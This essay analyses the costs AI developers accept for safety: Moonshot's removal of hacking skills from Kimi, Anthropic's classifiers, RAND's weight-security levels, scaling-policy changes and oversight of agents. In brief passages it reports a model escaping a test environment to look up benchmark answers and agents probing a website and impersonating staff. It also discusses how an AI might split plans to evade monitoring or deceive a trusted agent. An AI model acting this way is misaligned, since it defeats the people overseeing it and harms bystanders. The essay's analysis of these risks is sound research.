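In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI gave up some capability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it was about to release. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from both the text the model learned from and the practice tasks that rewarded it for succeeding.

Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts, which makes this one of the few commercial cases with a direct comparison. Both versions tried to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives results for two other models as well:

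| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, and put it behind a rival it would otherwise have beaten. They don't seem to have hurt Moonshot AI much in its main market. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI programming, compared with 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A customer who wants a programming assistant has little reason to care about the lost hacking ability, although a company that wants to test its own defences might.

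Moonshot made the decision itself, explaining that it didn't want to release a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company publishes its models' weights, so it can't monitor what people do with them or withdraw them later. Unlike a developer that runs its model on its own servers, it can't correct a mistake after release and has to take its precautions beforehand.

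Moonshot was also under pressure from two governments. The week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software. The proposal probably came too late to have caused the change, because Moonshot must already have done most of the training, but the company may have expected it. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. The company's previous model also drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could therefore have benefited from a reputation for caution, apart from any harm the change prevented.

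Moonshot's stated aim required it to give up little performance. Anyone could already download DeepSeek's model, so releasing a Moonshot model that scored slightly lower would not raise the best hacking score on this test among freely available models. Moonshot didn't try to bring the score back to the 33.3 percent of its previous version. Under the same aim, Moonshot could release a model that scored 94 percent if DeepSeek's next model scored 95.

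The model that remained was still very capable. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its ability to break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched one Anthropic had released in June, and that no open-weight model had previously reached that level. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot's loss of performance was real but limited, and anyone who downloads the model still gets much of the ability that worried governments.

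### Classifiers that became cheaper

Besides safety training, which changes the model itself, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate systems that scan conversations with Claude and block harmful content, especially help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. As a form of oversight, classifiers add to the alignment tax, mainly by requiring extra computing for every conversation they check.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that needed a lot of computing and refused too many harmless requests. An updated version still increased computing by 23.7 percent and wrongly refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests. Anthropic's researchers later wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that these penalties "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

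Anthropic then redesigned the classifiers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that engineers first replaced separate checks on questions and answers with one that reads both together, which was more accurate but needed 50 percent more computing. They offset the increase by running this check only on suspicious conversations. Another check, which needs much less computing, screens every conversation to identify the suspicious ones.

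Suppose a cheap check adds 0.5 percent to the cost of each conversation and an expensive one adds 40 percent. If the cheap check runs on every conversation and flags 1 in 100 for the expensive check, the average overhead is 0.5 + 0.01 × 40 = 0.9 percent. The cheap check can also flag some harmless conversations without annoying customers, because a flagged conversation gets a second check instead of an immediate refusal. Leike's example of generating extra answers only for difficult tasks keeps the average overhead down in the same way.

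Anthropic further reduced the computing needed for the first check by reusing the intermediate calculations Claude makes as it writes an answer. A simple formula applied to these calculations can estimate whether a conversation is harmful, so a second AI model doesn't have to read the text from the beginning.

| | Updated version of 2025 | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
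| Wrong refusals per million harmless requests | 3,800 | 500 |

The redesign took about a year. A developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models would have paid $237 million a year for the earlier version and about $10 million for the new one. The refusal figure comes from a month of real traffic to one Claude model, and the computing estimate applies to the traffic of another, so both may be somewhat different for other products.

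These figures fit the pattern in ordinary software, where suppliers rarely ship a protection with more than 10 percent overhead. But Anthropic began using classifiers before it had its most efficient design. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with classifiers to block help with weapons of mass destruction. Its own safety policy required them, although no regulator did, and dropping them would have meant breaking or rewriting a public promise. Anthropic was therefore willing to accept some overhead, but its researchers' remark about viability suggests that 23.7 percent was more than it wanted across its products.

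### Five levels of security for model weights

A developer also has to keep other people from stealing its models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, whereas running the finished model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and can use the model without any of its developer's restrictions.

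RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They then defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what it requires | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions | – |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Extra login checks, and weights kept on a few monitored systems | – |
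| 3 | Criminal gangs and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard | 2 |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and no personal devices nearby | 4 |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and supervision of everyone who enters | 8 |

The penalty grows quickly at the higher levels. Levels 1 and 2 consist mostly of good practice that any large company might follow. Level 4 requires sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At level 5, security takes priority over keeping the service running. If the isolated network fails during an emergency, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault, so customers may have to wait longer.

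RAND does not estimate the loss of research speed as a percentage, and its experts disagreed about how large it would be. Some thought a company had to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They disagreed most about measures that would change how researchers work together.

They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Some considered it a very useful protection that legitimate users would hardly notice, while others thought it ineffective and harmful. Both views can be right, depending on how busy the system is. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and each answer takes up 6 kilobytes, a research system that sends out 160,000 answers a day needs to release only about 1 gigabyte a day. At that limit, a thief would need more than five years to copy the weights. A popular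 product that sends out 100 million answers a day needs about 600 gigabytes, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would need less than four days. The limit therefore has little effect on users where few people use the model, but to protect a popular product it would have to restrict customers.

In 2024 RAND concluded that level 5 was "currently not possible". Level 5 would keep stored weights on an isolated network, but a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet. RAND recommended developing hardware that could run a model and release its answers without exposing the weights.

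### The price of the highest level

Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, later estimated in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a full-scale programme of level 5 data centres would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. The government would own the data centres, and companies would help to run them. The estimate includes the data centres themselves, which developers would need in some form anyway. Only the extra cost of security counts as a performance penalty, and Nevo doesn't say how large that would be.

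Nevo expects companies to spend too little on security if left alone, because of externalities and competition, as in the economic models. For example, if a foreign state hid a flaw in an American model to exploit in wartime, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime.

The developers' published plans support this view. In a 2025 framework, Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Level 2 isn't meant to stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely, but Nevo found no commitment in it to any concrete security measure. Either company may do more than it has promised, since publishing the details of its defences would help attackers.

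Even the best current practice falls short of level 5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The institute thinks developers probably won't reach that level before AI can automate AI research, unless something changes. Its task force wants American laboratories to be able to switch to level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. Nevo similarly recommends building the tools without necessarily using them yet.

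Preparing in this way is much less of a burden than working under full restrictions every day, so a developer might accept it even if it would refuse level 5 itself. The developer would still have to spend some of the money early, because secure buildings and specialized hardware take years to plan. The preparation helps only if the developer recognizes the danger in time. If foreign spies copied the weights two months into a six-month switch, completing the switch would not get them back.

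### Keeping ideas secret

Model weights are easier to guard than training methods, which can leak through a conversation at a conference. A rival that learns a developer's methods may be able to build a similar model without stealing any files. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that learned a year's worth of discoveries could get almost three times as much from its computers.

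Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, adapted the five levels to the protection of ideas. They think leading developers may already meet much of the first two levels, which impose little burden. Level 3 adds formal rules about who may see what and a programme to detect disloyal staff, but a company could still work in a recognizable way.

Levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the company works. It would have to divide its researchers into groups that know only part of the work, have them work in shielded rooms, and restrict their travel and communication. It might also need the government's help to vet them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does, because they affect daily conversations and not just one set of files. For example, two groups that aren't allowed to talk to each other could each spend a month on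 the same failed experiment, losing the company a month of work that one conversation could have saved.

A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. The largest penalty would then fall only on the few people and machines that handle the weights. This is like verifying only the critical part of a program. However, it leaves the company's discoveries exposed to any state willing to recruit its staff.

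### Promises that came due

Developers' safety policies may require them to accept penalties later. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards as the company's models became more dangerous, and a pause in training if those safeguards weren't ready. A pause could have been a far larger penalty than any classifier, but the promise imposed almost no penalty on Anthropic in 2023.

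In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the policy's third level of protection, so it applied that level, including the classifiers and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. Anthropic accepted these burdens before it knew for certain that the model required them. But shortly before the release, it changed the policy so that its security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. That made the standard easier to meet just as the company needed to meet it. RAND's level 3, by contrast, treats insiders as one of the main dangers.

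In February 2026 *TIME* reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train more powerful models without adequate safeguards. In its new policy, the company promised to report more publicly about risks and to consider delaying its work if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Executives argued that stopping alone would not help if competitors carried on. The race models predict this behavior from a developer that cares about safety but expects its rivals to care less. The change also means that the original promise overstated what Anthropic was willing to sacrifice by itself.

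Anthropic accepted a large loss that month when it refused to drop its last restrictions on military use, although its agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. It had a clear alternative and bore the loss itself, so its refusal is stronger evidence of willingness to pay than any policy document. The restrictions may also have helped it keep employees and attract other customers, so the $200 million isn't a precise measure of what they were worth to the company. Anthropic also couldn't know when it refused how much more the government would take away.

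## Whether these precedents carry over to AI

AI developers have been selling powerful models for only a few years, so forecasts of what they will sacrifice for safety depend partly on older cases. Some organizations have accepted enormous performance penalties for decades by confining them to a few critical parts, and AI developers might do the same. But nobody can specify exactly what a general-purpose AI is supposed to do, as engineers could for a bomb lock or a flight computer.

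### A hundredfold cost on one action in a thousand

The standard objection to expensive safeguards is that a developer who uses them will lose customers to one who doesn't. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Ozzie Gooen answers that this assumes the developer applies the safeguards to everything its AI does. If only a few actions could cause a catastrophe, the developer can spend heavily on those and leave the rest alone. Suppose 0.1 percent of actions cost 100 times as much as before. The average cost is then

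0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099

times the original, an overhead of about 10 percent. The extra money could pay for repeated checks on each critical action, or for a separate model that engineers have designed to be transparent and vetted more thoroughly.

Organizations have accepted several large penalties by limiting them to a small part of the system. Engineers verify 10,000 lines of code and use them to contain a million, and a slow, hardened processor on Mars checks the answers of a fast, unreliable one. Gooen suggests that AI developers could do something similar by learning to recognize critical tasks, such as work on the next leading model. They could also design processes so that critical work passes through a small amount of computing. Companies already do this with money, by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and making everyone else submit a request.

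The 10 percent figure holds only if critical actions are very rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify almost a million actions by customers' AI agents, which are systems that can run programs, send messages and use other tools. About 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Using a hundred times as much computing for those would add 79 percent to the total. Irreversibility is also only a rough guide to danger. An email to a customer can't be recalled but seldom matters much, whereas an agent could weaken a safety test with a change that is easy to undo if anyone notices it. These estimates also assume that critical actions use no more computing than other actions. If the critical 0.1 percent of actions used 1 percent of the computing, the overhead would be 99 percent.

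Errors in sorting actions can be worse than a high average overhead. Suppose one action in 1,000 is critical, all critical actions are equally risky, and a filter catches 90 percent of them. Even if the high-overhead treatment removes 99 percent of the risk from every action it reaches, 10.9 percent of the original risk remains, nearly all of it in the actions the filter missed. If the filter also flags 1 percent of harmless actions, the overhead rises from about 9 percent to 108 percent, because false alarms outnumber correct flags by 11 to one. A low-overhead second check could reduce that burden, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers, but it wouldn't catch the actions the first filter missed.

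Some dangers arise only from a combination of actions. An agent might read a password, open a network connection and copy a file, and each step could look routine. Anthropic could examine its customers' actions only one at a time, so it can't tell from its data how often routine steps add up to something serious. An AI that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to split its plan into such steps.

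Gooen accepts that risk might be spread too widely across tasks for anyone to isolate it, but doesn't expect this if developers make a decent effort. The bank-account approach is the better answer to the objection because it doesn't require anyone to recognize a dangerous plan. An agent without access to the account can't empty it directly, even if its steps look harmless, though it might deceive the trusted agent that has access.

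People are currently less involved in AI agents' work when the tasks are more complex. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users, who may bring more of the complex tasks, tend to give agents more freedom. Those users still pay attention, interrupting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

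*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise accepts that people can't approve every action, and recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It would also let developers relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That would reduce the work of oversight, but success on a thousand routine tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will handle a rare critical one.

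### Safety that customers will buy

A developer doesn't need to sacrifice anything if the safer system earns more money. Regulators can make safer systems more profitable by fining companies that sell unsafe ones or excluding those companies from a market. A reputation for safety can attract customers, as it did for Volvo, which spent decades advertising the safety of its cars. It can also attract researchers who would refuse to work for a reckless company. And some customers, such as lawyers who would be blamed for an AI's false statements, need the safer product themselves.

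*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) offers some evidence of demand for privacy from a survey of 1,999 American users. Each participant chose between imaginary subscriptions that differed in price and in how the company handled data. On average, their choices implied they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, and more for sensitive tasks. Nobody paid, so the figure may be too high. In the experiments by Hastings and colleagues, people put a much higher price on an imaginary slowdown than on a real one.

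Trust seems hard to turn into market share. Participants who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT favoured Claude by 59 to 41 percent, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of all users and Claude for 7 percent. Of the people who used Claude, 76 percent ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of those who had only heard of it. People choosing an assistant they already trust may explain part of that gap.

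Zou also found that nearly everyone worried about privacy, but that people acted on this worry mainly when they knew what a company did with their data. Processor buyers are similarly uninformed about security. Developers could reduce the problem by publishing test results that customers can understand.

Privacy protects the customer who pays for it, but the survey didn't ask whether users would pay to keep an AI from helping someone attack strangers. Customers have a poor record of buying that kind of protection. Customer demand can therefore support accuracy, reliability and privacy, but protection for outsiders depends much more on regulation and liability.

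### Engineering without a specification

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions. In 2022 Achiam imagined hundreds of pages describing how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error would be acceptable. If writing them is feasible, aviation's experience carries over fairly directly, because flight software certification also starts from written requirements.

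Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering company, disagrees in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. Byrnes's former colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor for a spacecraft that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and what heat, vibration or attack it had to withstand. They used models to predict the performance of the whole device from the properties of its parts. Their tests produced measurements to compare with the models, not just a pass or a fail, so that any mismatch would reveal something they had overlooked.

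Byrnes argues that none of this works for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which might be able to found and run a company like Amazon by itself. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because nobody had invented one. An AI that could invent such a business would be valuable because it could do work for which its owner couldn't write instructions.

One reply is that engineers need to specify only what the system must not do. A commenter on Byrnes's post cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's methods, which start from unwanted outcomes and work back to the conditions that allow them. If lightning must not strike a device, the design should keep it indoors during storms. Byrnes answers that nobody knows how to guarantee even "don't break the law" to an engineer's standard. A long list of prohibitions would be unnecessary for an AI that obeyed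 their spirit, and a capable AI that obeyed only their letter would find loopholes.

Another commenter would settle for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometres an hour and then driving it fast in cold rain. The test results are accurate, but they don't show how the car will behave in the rain. Predicting that requires a deep understanding of how the car works, and researchers don't yet understand AI models that well.

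Using several AIs to check one another could help if their failures were independent. If each of three systems misbehaved once in 1,000 cases, all three would misbehave together only once in a billion cases. But copies of one model may share a flaw, and then they could all fail together as often as once in 1,000 cases. The Mars rover's repeated calculations have the same weakness.

Byrnes still thinks AGI needs engineering to this standard. A powerful AI will have to behave well the first time it has a real chance to seize control, just as the spacecraft's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere. Byrnes suggests that a specification might have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, but admits to not knowing how to write or test one.

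Another commenter points out that AI companies already write long and growing specifications for how today's chatbots should answer questions, such as medical ones. The disagreement with Achiam is mainly about whether that approach will keep working for far more capable systems.

If Byrnes is right, the cost of a certified airliner or a verified kernel is a poor guide to the alignment tax on AGI, because an aircraft maker can buy strong evidence that its software works, while an AI developer couldn't buy equivalent evidence for AGI at any price. The precedents are more useful for the software around a model. Engineers can specify which files an agent may open and which networks it may reach, and verify the program that enforces those limits. Such a program could keep a model off the internet, but it couldn't ensure that the model gives honest advice.

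### Rivals, outsiders and a short accident record

Competition may keep AI developers from accepting penalties that other industries tolerate, as the race models predict. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in its *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less. A company that stopped improving its product would soon face nearly free alternatives.

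Airbus and Boeing can bear a large performance penalty despite fierce competition because both follow similar certification rules. No authority has comparable power over both American and Chinese AI developers, and people in one country can download an open model released in another.

Outsiders have already had to deal with the consequences of AI developers' work. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* ran the headline "OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face". Hugging Face hosts other developers' models. In October, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff during an alignment evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The agents didn't reach any private data. These small incidents show that bystanders can be harmed, but they provide little evidence about how large a serious accident would be.

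Insurers, courts and regulators can't estimate what a safeguard is worth without a longer record. A few years without a catastrophe wouldn't be enough, because even if the chance of one were 20 percent a year, three years would pass without one about half the time. Managers who doubted the danger could treat those three years as proof that their precautions were sufficient.

Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample. Two bomber crashes led the US government to change its policy, even though no American weapon has ever exploded accidentally with a nuclear yield. But the government owned the weapons and would have been held responsible for an explosion, whereas a company whose AI nearly harms strangers may have little reason even to report the incident.

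### What an overhead costs in time

AI is becoming cheaper so quickly that a developer may be able to offset a safeguard's cost within weeks. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents within 18 months.

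Suppose safeguards multiply a developer's costs by *k*. The developer can offer the protected system at the original cost once prices have fallen by the same factor, which takes

years = ln *k* / ln 13,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 10 percent overhead, *k* is 1.1, and the answer is 0.037 years, or about two weeks. Doubling the cost is equivalent to a little over three months, and a hundredfold cost on every action to about 22 months. The developer doesn't catch up with an unprotected rival, whose costs keep falling too, but remains about two weeks behind.

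The same formula can express a delay as an increase in cost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. At Epoch AI's rate, that wait is equivalent to multiplying costs by 1.5 to 1.9. A company that accepted it would therefore sacrifice far more than one that accepted a 10 percent overhead.

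These results depend heavily on the rate. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. Two other estimates of falling prices are much lower:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost or price | Delay equal to a 10% overhead | Delay equal to doubled costs | Cost factor equal to a 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, just after a score is first reached | 75-fold | 8 days | 1.9 months | 2.0 to 2.9 |
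| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 14 days | 3.2 months | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after a score is first reached | 4.7-fold | 22 days | 5.4 months | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.4-fold | 28 days | 6.7 months | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Zhu | 1.7-fold | 68 days | 16 months | 1.09 to 1.13 |

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the yearly fall at 71 percent after adjusting for quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) puts it at about 40 percent for January 2025 to July 2026. The estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu followed the advertised price per token (a short piece of text) across the whole market and adjusted it for the models' capability. Zhu's estimate is also so uncertain that a doubling of costs could be equivalent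 to anywhere from nine months to six years of falling prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold fall each year, which is between these results and Epoch AI's average.

Falling prices are an imperfect measure of a lead at the frontier, because they show how quickly an existing level of performance becomes cheaper, not how quickly someone reaches a new one. A company can offset a 10 percent overhead by buying more computing, but if it needs a more capable model than any that exists, it has to wait until someone trains one. Some of the early fall in prices may also come from shrinking profit margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors match it. If a safeguard makes training more expensive, the relevant rate is the fall in the computing needed to train a model of given capability, which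 is about sixfold a year according to Epoch AI's capabilities index. A 10 percent increase in training costs would then be equivalent to 19 days of progress.

The conversion doesn't work at all for safeguards that depend on people, because their wages don't fall with the price of computing. Suppose a task requires $1 of computing and 10 cents of human checking, an overhead of 10 percent. If the computing becomes 13 times cheaper in a year, its cost falls to less than 8 cents, and the same check adds 130 percent. To keep the overhead at 10 percent, the company would have to check about one task in 13 or hand most of the checking to AI. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task has fallen at all, which is another reason not to assume that the total cost of using AI is falling as fast as benchmark costs.

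### Buyers and vendors

An AI developer's willingness to accept a large performance penalty for security may depend on whether it wants the protection for its own work or has to sell it to customers. The NSA bought its secure mail system to protect its own work, whereas Digital Equipment Corporation needed customers for its VAX kernel and found too few.

Like the NSA, a developer would be harmed by its own lapses when it guards its model weights or uses AI in its own research. A thief could take an asset worth billions of dollars, and an unreliable AI could damage the company's next model. If the comparison holds, developers will accept slow and expensive precautions in this work without a regulator's order, but only up to the value of their own expected loss. Society might want much stronger precautions. If foreign spies stole a model for military use and never competed with its developer,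 the developer may lose little.

The evidence from inside companies is mixed. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind planned only RAND's second level of security for some dangerous models, less than one would expect from an owner guarding a critical asset. At Anthropic, employees using Claude Code intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. They were probably right to intervene less, since Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period. Still, the decline gives no reason to expect that staff will maintain oversight that slows their work just because they have no outside customers to please.

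When a protection mainly helps customers or strangers, the developer's position is closer to Digital's. It will probably adopt safeguards with a small overhead, resist those above roughly 10 percent, and wait for a regulator or a large customer before paying for strong evidence of safety. Anthropic's classifiers fit this prediction fairly well, because the company used a high-overhead version where its own policy required it and then worked to reduce the overhead.

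AI developers have a large advantage over Digital because they can divide a fixed cost among many more customers. If a proof and evaluation cost $50 million, a hypothetical figure, the cost divided among 100 million users would be 50 cents per user. Repeating the work for three new models a year would raise that to $1.50 per user a year. A developer should therefore be more willing to pay for research and testing than for a safeguard that adds computing to every answer.

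The two comparisons lead to opposite predictions about systems that a developer uses internally before release. A company that acts like a buyer would be especially careful with a model that helps build its successor, while one that acts like a vendor would save its best safeguards for the products its customers see. The wait Amodei proposed would apply to this internal use, but he proposed it as part of legislation that would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so it is not evidence that Anthropic would accept the delay alone.
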